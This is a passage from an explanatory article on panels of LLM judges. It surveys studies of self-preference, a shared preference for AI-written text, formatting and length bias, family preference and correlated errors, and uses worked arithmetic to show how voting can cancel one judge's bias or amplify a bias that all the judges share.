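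Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the judges can still vote, but with unequal weights. The strong judge's vote weighs 2.20 and each weak judge's vote weighs 0.41. The weak judges' votes total 0.81, so they cannot outvote the strong judge, and the panel is right 90 per cent of the time. Ai and colleagues describe this as the exceptional case, in which one model is so much better than the rest that weighting cannot improve on that model alone. If the other two judges were each right 80 per cent of the time, each of their votes would weigh 1.39. Together they could outvote the strong judge, and the panel would be right about 93 per cent of the time.

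A voter that does no better than a coin flip has a weight of ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) points out that a voter with less than 50 per cent accuracy has a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side. A voter that is right 30 per cent of the time is therefore as useful as one that is right 70 per cent of the time. If LLaMA 3.2-1B and 3.2-3B do no better than coin flips, accuracy weights would remove them from the résumé panel, and GPT-4o's gap would go back to 82 per cent.

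Part of the problem is that a single accuracy figure describes a self-preferring judge badly. The judge in the example is right in all 70 pairs where its own summary is better, but in only 10 of the 30 where the human summary is better. Its vote for a human summary is conclusive because it casts one only when that summary is better, but its vote for its own summary is weak evidence because it also votes that way in two-thirds of the pairs where the human summary is better.

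An evaluator could therefore estimate two accuracy rates for each judge and use them to weight the judge's votes for and against its own text separately. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses two rates per judge this way, though for general yes-or-no labels rather than authorship. In simulations with six independent judges of unequal quality, weighted voting was more accurate than equal voting.

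To learn the weights, an evaluator normally has to pay people to label pairs with the correct answer. Ai and colleagues instead estimate each model's accuracy without labels, from how its answers relate to those of the other models. Their weighted votes consistently beat majority voting on the datasets they tried. But they assume that the order of the options does not affect a model's answer, which is often false for small judges.

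Weak judges can still help an evaluator estimate how certain a verdict is. Li tested this on four sets of labelled comparisons, using half of each set to learn how much to trust the judges. Dropping the weaker judges improved the panel's accuracy, but keeping them gave better probabilities. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, the error score for the probabilities was 0.016 with all 38 judges and 0.019 with the best five. Disagreement from a weak judge can indicate that a pair is difficult, even if that judge's vote is a poor guide to the winner. The résumé panel does not use this information because it outputs only a letter.

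These calculations mostly assume that judges make independent errors, but errors in real panels are far from independent. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimate that 32 judges gave only about as much information on whether an answer was right as two independent votes would.

### Panels of capable models

The panel that Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024 has three members, like the résumé panel, but is otherwise very different. It replaces the large judge with Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, three smaller models each able to judge alone. The résumé panel keeps the large judge, and its other two members come from one family.

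Verga and colleagues at Cohere first tested the panel on factual questions. Each judge saw a model's answer and a reference answer, and marked the model's answer correct or incorrect. The panel's verdict was the majority vote. Cohere's own annotators marked the same answers without knowing which model had written them.

The table shows how well each judge agreed with the annotators, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

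| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but so did two of its members on their own. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions also depended on the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected it was drawing on its own knowledge instead of just comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its κ rose from 0.627 to 0.725, still slightly below the panel's.

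The panel scored 0.014 higher than its best member on Natural Questions and 0.004 higher on TriviaQA, but 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. A panel of three accurate judges with independent errors should gain more than that. Command R was the best judge on TriviaQA and Haiku was the best on the other two datasets, so the panel's main advantage may be that an evaluator does not have to know in advance which judge is best.

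A second test used Chatbot Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which judges compare each model's answer with a standard one. Judges gave scores from 1 to 5, and the three judges often gave three different scores, so Verga and colleagues averaged them instead of taking a majority. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the resulting ranking of models matched the ranking from people's votes. It was 0.778 for the panel, 0.667 for GPT-4 and 0.730 for the best single member, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 as judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, but that version came fourth in people's votes.

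The study also provides some evidence on self-preference. On questions that require several steps of research, Verga and colleagues measured how far each judge's marks for a model departed from the annotators' marks. On one of the two question sets, each model that also served as a judge received its most inflated marks from itself. Overall, the panel's departures varied least from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. If one judge in three inflates its own marks, averaging the marks keeps only a third of the inflation, and a majority vote removes it unless another judge agrees. Verga and colleagues did not calculate a preference gap, so their figures cannot be compared with those from the résumé study.

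Their panel was also cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. At the time, running all three models cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The résumé panel costs slightly more than the large judge alone, because the employer still pays for the large judge.

These models are now old, and Verga and colleagues tested only one panel on a few kinds of task. They left open how to choose the members, and whether a panel would work for mathematics or reasoning. Still, Haiku and Command R could often correct another judge's mistake because they could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Nobody has shown that the résumé panel's LLaMA 3.2-1B and 3.2-3B can do this for résumés.

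### Models that correct one another in training

A panel has to run every member on every comparison. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, use a group of models only during training, after which each model judges alone. Their method, Genii, needs no human labels:

1. One model writes several answers to a question, five in the main experiments.
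2. Each of the other models writes its own answer to the same question.
3. A separate program converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar each of the first model's answers is to the others. The average similarity is the answer's consistency score.
4. The models take turns in the first role, so that every model's answers receive scores.
5. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, and every model in the group trains to make the high-scoring answer more likely and the low-scoring one less likely.

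Training moves each model towards what the group tends to write, which Liu and colleagues expect to improve its judgement. The models never vote on which answer is better, although the method's name refers to polling. After training, a model's earlier wrong answers had higher perplexity for it, meaning they had become less familiar. If judges favour familiar text, as Wataoka and colleagues argue, this should weaken the model's preference for those answers.

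Liu and colleagues tested two groups of models, one from three families and the other consisting of three sizes of Qwen2.5. They measured the rate of harmful self-preference, which is how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one. The table shows this rate before and after training, along with accuracy on UltraFeedback, a set of general comparisons.

| Group and judge | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
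|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: Llama3.1-8B | 7.0 → 5.1% | 3.1 → 1.6% | 4.0 → 1.3% | 47.2 → 46.0% |
| Mixed: Gemma2-9B | 32.4 → 28.9% | 40.6 → 34.4% | 46.4 → 40.7% | 59.9 → 63.5% |
| Mixed: Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5 → 52.1% | 62.9 → 50.4% | 70.1 → 49.2% | 62.3 → 64.8% |
| Qwen: 3B | 35.1 → 17.3% | 40.5 → 21.1% | 32.0 → 17.4% | 55.3 → 56.0% |
| Qwen: 7B | 63.5 → 29.6% | 62.9 → 34.7% | 70.1 → 40.8% | 62.3 → 63.2% |
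| Qwen: 14B | 48.2 → 38.1% | 45.5 → 39.0% | 21.4 → 31.1% | 65.3 → 68.8% |

Harmful self-preference fell in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception is the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, which picked its own wrong answers more often on TriviaQA after training with the two smaller Qwen models. Its accuracy still rose on all five sets of general comparisons that Liu and colleagues used. Unlike a panel with coins, Genii therefore seems to reduce self-preference without making a strong judge less accurate, though the smaller Qwen models became less accurate on some sets.

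The measure does not control for the ordinary confusion that Roytburg and colleagues identified. A judge can also score well by declaring ties, which the prompt allows. That may explain why Llama3.1-8B almost never picked its own wrong answer, even though its accuracy on UltraFeedback was below 50 per cent.

Weaker models helped stronger ones in some cases. Gemma2-9B reached 56.1 per cent accuracy on UltraFeedback when it trained without the other two models, and 62.6 per cent when it trained with Llama3.1-8B, the weakest judge in the mixed group. A poor judge can still write useful answers, and Genii uses only the answers. The small models on the résumé panel, however, contribute only their verdicts.

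Liu and colleagues also tried having one model judge the same pair several times and taking the majority verdict. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's harmful self-preference on TriviaQA from 70.1 to 75.0 per cent, since every vote came from the same biased judge. For that model, the repeated verdicts took 15 GPU hours and Genii took 13.3, mostly for training. Once trained, a model needs only one pass per comparison. But training requires access to the model's weights, which an employer using GPT-4o does not have. Liu and colleagues also tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

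## Biases that all the judges share

A panel can correct one judge's bias if the other members do not have it. If every member shares the bias, voting does not help and can make the panel more biased than any of its members.

### A preference in three parts

A judge may give AI-written text a higher mark than it deserves for several reasons. It may have a shared bias, which other judges have too. It may also have a bias of its own, such as a liking for text it wrote itself. The rest is noise, which raises some marks and lowers others without any pattern. For judge j and text i,

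mark − deserved mark = s + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where s is the shared bias, uⱼ is the judge's own bias and eᵢⱼ is the noise.

Suppose model A wrote a cover letter that deserves 6 out of 10, and A is one of three judges grading it. All three add 1 point because they are biased toward AI prose, and A adds another 1.5 because it wrote the letter. Noise changes the three scores by −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2, so the judges give 8.4, 7.3 and 6.8, an average of 7.5. Averaging cancels the noise and reduces the effect of A's own bias from 1.5 points to 0.5, or to 0.17 on a panel of nine. It does not reduce the 1 point that all the judges add, and adding more judges with the same bias would not reduce it either.

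Comparing the three judges' marks would not reveal the shared point either, because all three include it. It can be found only by comparing their marks with a standard from outside the panel, such as marks from people.

Majority voting can make a shared bias larger. Suppose three judges vote independently, and each picks the AI text in 90 per cent of pairs that are equal in quality. All three pick it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and exactly two pick it with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, so the panel picks the AI text 97 per cent of the time. Its preference gap is 0.94, compared with 0.80 for each judge. The effect grows with the size of the panel.

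| Each judge picks the AI text | Panel of three | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

The same arithmetic underlies the Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result often used to justify panels. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows. But the vote also amplifies a preference for AI text if most members tend to choose it.

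This amplification is stronger when the judges' choices are independent. If all three judges picked the human text in the same 10 pairs out of 100, the panel would pick the AI text in the other 90, as each judge does alone. Real judges partly agree on which pairs are exceptions, so a real panel would usually amplify the bias less than the table suggests.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models tend to choose items described by an AI over items described by a person. Their design comes from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching applications under names that suggest different backgrounds. The items were 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B)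 each wrote a competing description. The same models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

The researchers tried to keep the facts the same in the human and model versions. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a plain list of features, and each model wrote from that list and the product's title. For papers, the models were given the full text without its abstract and told to match the original abstract's length, because their abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long. The films were less well controlled because the models were given only the title and year, so the plot details had to come from their training.

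The judges had to choose which product, paper or film to recommend, not which text was better written. A judge that preferred the AI version was therefore treating the description's style as evidence about the item.

Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI description.

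| AI author | Items | People | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

The evidence is strongest for products, where people preferred the human descriptions and the models preferred the AI ones. But the human sample was small, with 13 research assistants in total and six for each kind of item.

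People could also answer that they had no preference, which may exaggerate the differences between people and models. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), includes these answers in the total when calculating the human percentages, although the models had to choose. Leaving them out would raise the human percentages in that version by 2 to 8 points. A similar correction to the table would noticeably reduce the differences for papers and films but would leave most of the difference for products.

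### The objection that AI text is better

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that models might choose AI descriptions because those descriptions are better. LLMs write fluent and concise prose, and human text can be less polished even if it contains the same information. Yu also suggests that the models may favour the style without recognising that an AI wrote the text.

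Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer that experts typically wrote the product descriptions and abstracts, since online sellers often hire professional writers, and scientists take care over their abstracts. The film summaries came from Wikipedia, which volunteers edit. Kulveit and colleagues also define the bias as the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeds people's. If AI text were visibly better, people would choose it too. They accept that style may be the cause of the bias, but argue that treating style as evidence that a product is good is still a mistake.

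This answer holds for products, where people mostly chose the human version. For papers, people also favoured GPT-4's abstracts, so quality could explain much of the models' preference, and only the remaining 17 points are evidence of bias. The definition also assumes that the assistants' choices are a fair standard. The models could be responding to a real advantage that people miss, although the study offers no evidence of this.

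The objection matters for panels because judges can also agree for good reasons. If five judges all choose the AI résumé, a reader cannot tell from the vote whether they all noticed a better summary or all like the same phrases.

### How much of the preference is for a model's own text

The same five models wrote descriptions and judged them, so the results also show whether each model favoured its own descriptions over those of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, arranged the results for each kind of item in a table, with a row for each model as author and a column for each as judge. Each cell gives the share of choices in which that judge picked that author's text over the human one. In the five cells on the diagonal, each model judged its own text.

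For a full table of this kind, the own-text premium is simple to calculate:

premium = average of the 5 diagonal cells − average of the other 20

A model that writes especially attractive text raises its whole row, and a judge that strongly favors AI text raises its whole column. Neither effect changes the premium, because each row and each column has exactly one diagonal cell.

For products, the diagonal cells averaged 0.788 and the others 0.775, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. The combined estimate was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested whether chance could explain this by reassigning which judge counted as the author's own model in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these assignments gave a premium at least as large, so the result is compatible with no premium.

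A premium of a few points could still exist. Żatuchin estimates that the test had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but it could not reliably detect one below about 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The analysis uses Laurito and colleagues' public data, so others can check it.

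The shared preference was much larger. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, so a panel of any three would also have preferred GPT-4's.

Żatuchin applied the same test to a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues and found a premium of 14.8 points. In that study, four models answered questions after reading two passages, one found by search and one written by a model. A model's own passage usually contains the answer the model would give without it, so the premium may reflect agreement with the answer more than a preference for the prose.

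These results fit Xu and colleagues' finding that, when two AI summaries competed, only DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own after the adjustment for style. They don't prove that the résumé judges' preference is mostly shared, because the models and tasks were different. If it is mostly shared, a panel of large judges would be a poor remedy. Suppose GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 all judged GPT-4o's summaries against human ones, and each had the same gap as with its own summaries (82, 79 and 72 per cent). If they voted independently, the formula for three voters gives the panel a gap of 93 per cent, so it would pick GPT-4o's summary in about 97 of 100 matched pairs, whereas GPT-4o alone picked it in 91. Xu and colleagues did not test such a panel.

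### Headings and bullet points

Judges can also share a preference unrelated to who wrote the text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured how five judges from four developers respond to formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, also wrote the 50 pairs of answers used in the test. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one used markdown, which marks headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other was plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict.

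Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the formatted answer minus the share favoring the plain one, so 0 is neutral. The table also includes a similar score for length, from pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other that added no facts.

| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
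| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it need not be a bias. To compare the judges with people, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked the formatted version 57 per cent of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges picked it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 53 per cent of the time. The human result is weak evidence, because one of the two people designed the study and they agreed with each other on only 53 per cent of pairs, hardly more than chance. Still, it suggests that people have no strong preference between the versions.

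The bias also depended on the subject, with scores ranging from 0.40 to 1.00 on factual questions and from −0.45 to 0.40 on creative writing. Bullet points are more useful in a list of facts than in a story, so part of the preference for them on factual questions may be reasonable.

A panel can correct a bias only if some of its judges have the opposite bias. Suppose that judges vote independently and never declare a tie. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3-70B would then have a formatting bias of 0.82, higher than that of any member, even though the three models come from different developers. Length bias is easier to correct because the judges disagree about length. Llama prefers longer answers, while Claude and GPT-4o slightly prefer shorter ones, so a panel of these three would have a length bias of only 0.14. An evaluator who has measured the judges' biases can therefore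 look for members whose biases offset one another.

Changing the prompt has an advantage over voting here because it can affect every judge at once. But the prompts Soumik tried left most of the formatting bias in place. Requiring step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. A longer prompt that combined reasoning with marks on five criteria reduced Llama's bias to 0.35 but raised Claude's to 0.73.

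Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling judges to ignore formatting. Converting the answers is more dependable because it works even if a judge doesn't follow the instruction. An employer could easily convert résumés to one format, but has no equally simple way to remove the phrasing that LLMs share.

### Preferences within a model family

Some biases are specific to one model family, so only some members of a mixed panel have them. Awuni and colleagues studied four families and found that answers did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with a judge from their own family.

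Comparing the scores that different judges gave Qwen separates a family preference from a general one. On a scale where 0.5 is even, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average score of 0.620. The judges from the other three families also rated Qwen above even, at 0.544 on average, so the family preference is only the difference, 0.076. The Yi family had the same difference, but the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the other judges gave them 0.421 on average. An evaluator who looked only at how each judge ranks the families would call the Qwen judge heavily biased and the Yi judge almost fair.

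The general preference for Qwen's answers may reflect their quality, a shared bias, or both. The experiment cannot separate these because the other judges are also LLMs.

Familiarity seems to account for much of the family preference. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable the opening of every answer was to each judge. The typical probability per token was about 0.50 for answers from the judge's own family and 0.25 for the rest. In a regression that controls for measured quality, style and length, a shared family raised the odds of a favourable verdict by about 35 per cent. Adding predictability to the regression reduced that increase to 12 per cent and the underlying coefficient by 61 per cent. The researchers do not claim that familiarity caused 61 per cent of the preference. Good writing may also be more predictable, and coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a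 variable is added, even if that variable explains none of the preference.

The choice of judges can affect who wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel that had one judge from each model family to panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the two contestants. The outcome changed in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Some of these changes may come from unstable judges, because 55 per cent of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Random errors alone should change the verdicts of a judge with a steady preference at most half the time, so the order of the answers must have influenced some of the judges.

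A balanced panel has one judge from each model family, which spreads the self-preference advantage among the AI contestants. It does not help a person who writes without AI, because that person has no related judge on the panel.

By contrast, all three judges on the résumé panel for LLaMA 3.3-70B came from one family. If the small models had favoured LLaMA's summaries, this panel should have kept more of the large judge's bias than the others. Its gap was instead the smallest of the three, at 23 per cent, so the result shows no sign of a family preference. We would expect this if the small models were voting mostly at random.

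### Wrong on the same items

A shared preference is different from correlated errors, which occur when judges make mistakes on the same items. For example, two judges who both misread double negatives might wrongly choose the AI text in some pairs and the human text in others. Their errors would be correlated even though neither judge favoured AI or human authors.

Researchers often measure this correlation with the coefficient φ (phi). If two judges have the same error rate p,

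φ = (share of items both get wrong − p²)/(p(1 − p))

The correlation φ between two judges' errors is 1 if they make all their mistakes on the same items, and 0 if the mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 items. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 9. If they are both wrong on 17, φ is (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.38.

This coefficient can be zero even when judges share a preference. Suppose each judge independently picks the AI text 90 per cent of the time, whichever text is better. In a set of pairs where the human text is always better, each judge is wrong 90 per cent of the time. Any two are both wrong in 81 per cent of the pairs, exactly the share expected from unrelated errors, so φ is zero. If the set also includes an equal number of pairs where the AI text is better, each judge is wrong in half of all the pairs and any two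 are both wrong in 41 per cent. φ is then 0.64, although the judges have not changed. An evaluator should therefore measure φ and the direction of the errors separately.

The correlation also determines how much information a panel adds. For k judges with equal error rates, the variance of the average error is

p(1 − p)/k × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The first part is the variance for k independent judges, and the bracket shows how much the correlation increases it. Dividing the number of judges by the bracket gives the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

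effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. As the panel grows, the number of votes it counts as approaches 1/φ, so with a φ of 0.4 no panel can count as more than 2.5 votes.

### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

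The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent.

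Kohli found much the same on other tasks.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (better of two answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

RewardBench is the closest to what an LLM judge usually does. Some of the judges' "errors" on the sentence pairs may be reasonable readings, since people often disagreed about the right label. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

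The judges in Kohli's data also shared a preference for the label "contradiction". When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the confusions were pairs wrongly labelled as contradictions, although contradictions made up only 16.5 per cent of the items. This preference does not explain all of the correlation between the judges' errors, because the errors remained correlated within each type of item.

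Several obvious remedies did little. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised MNLI accuracy only to 72.2 per cent, even though Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights. Step-by-step reasoning made the errors more correlated and lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival developers.

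A wider survey also found correlated errors, but found that the developer mattered more. Kohli reports that Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on some tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The correlation was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that models make more similar mistakes as they improve. Kim and colleagues caution that good models could make the same mistake because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others.

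The correlation varies between panels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average of 0.21 among ten judges, which made their votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. When they used the judges' verdicts to compare systems, up to 28 per cent of the comparisons had a significant winner only if they ignored the shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, find the mistakes that judges share and choose a voting method.

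Replacing LLMs with another kind of automatic grader may not remove the shared biases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with commercial "decision models", which grade text against a set of criteria. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and both kinds of judge gave lower grades than human raters. Possible causes include overly literal reading, similar training and a reluctance to award top grades, but the study could not distinguish between them.

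### Better than the average judge

Verga and colleagues' panel of three smaller models agreed with people better than GPT-4 did. Kohli reconciles this with his own results by noting that panels generally beat their average member, whereas he compares his panel with its best member. His figures fit this explanation. On MNLI, the panel's accuracy was 72.0 per cent, against an average of 67.5 per cent for its nine judges. But an evaluator with enough labelled examples could find the best judge and use it alone, at a fraction of the cost.

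Panels may also help when judges have opposite biases. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI-generated answers about global health, GPT-5 marked more harshly than people did, and most of the other judges marked more leniently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of giving a higher rather than a lower mark were nearly six times those of a human evaluator. A panel can balance a harsh judge with a lenient one, but even the best combinations improved results only slightly.

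Neither result addresses a preference that all the judges share. A panel can be more accurate than its average judge and still favour AI text more than that judge does, because voting can correct mistakes that only a few judges make while amplifying a preference they all share.

### Whether small models escape the preference

The small models on the résumé panel might be useful because they lack a preference that larger models share. The 2024 version of Laurito and colleagues' study, which included smaller models as judges, offers some evidence on this. The table shows how often each model chose the item with GPT-4's description over the one with a human's description. The two figures for products come from different writing prompts.

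| Judge | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% and 56% | 52% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 84% and 82% | 71% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83% and 86% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 84% and 86% | 73% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% and 79% | 82% |

Only the smallest model showed almost no preference. Llama-3-8B favoured AI product descriptions about as much as Llama-3-70B did. Size may not be the reason, but if it is, a model must be very small to avoid the preference. The voters on the résumé panel, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, are smaller than any model in the table.

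A near-even split is also weak evidence of fairness. People in the same version chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent if "no preference" answers are left out. A small model that judged as people do would have been near those figures, but Qwen1.5-4B was near the 50 per cent expected by chance. It also chose the first product 68 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues excluded several other small models, mostly because over 80 per cent of their answers were unusable. Another, Qwen1.5-0.5B, picked the first option in 89 per cent of pairs.

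Awuni and colleagues also found that family preference was weaker in smaller judges but still present, at 4.6 points for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 6.7 for the larger ones. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar mistakes, which is another reason to include weaker models, since their errors should overlap less with those of the large judge. But weaker models also make more errors, and low overlap alone doesn't make a vote useful, because even a model that votes at random has errors unrelated to those of other judges.

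A capable judge can lack a bias that other judges share. In Soumik's study, GPT-4o was nearly neutral about formatting, and it agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers 65 per cent of the time, about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest formatting bias. To counter formatting bias, such a model would be a much better voter than a coin flip. But GPT-4o also had the largest preference gap of the résumé judges, so evaluators have to test a prospective voter for each bias separately, on the kind of text it will grade.
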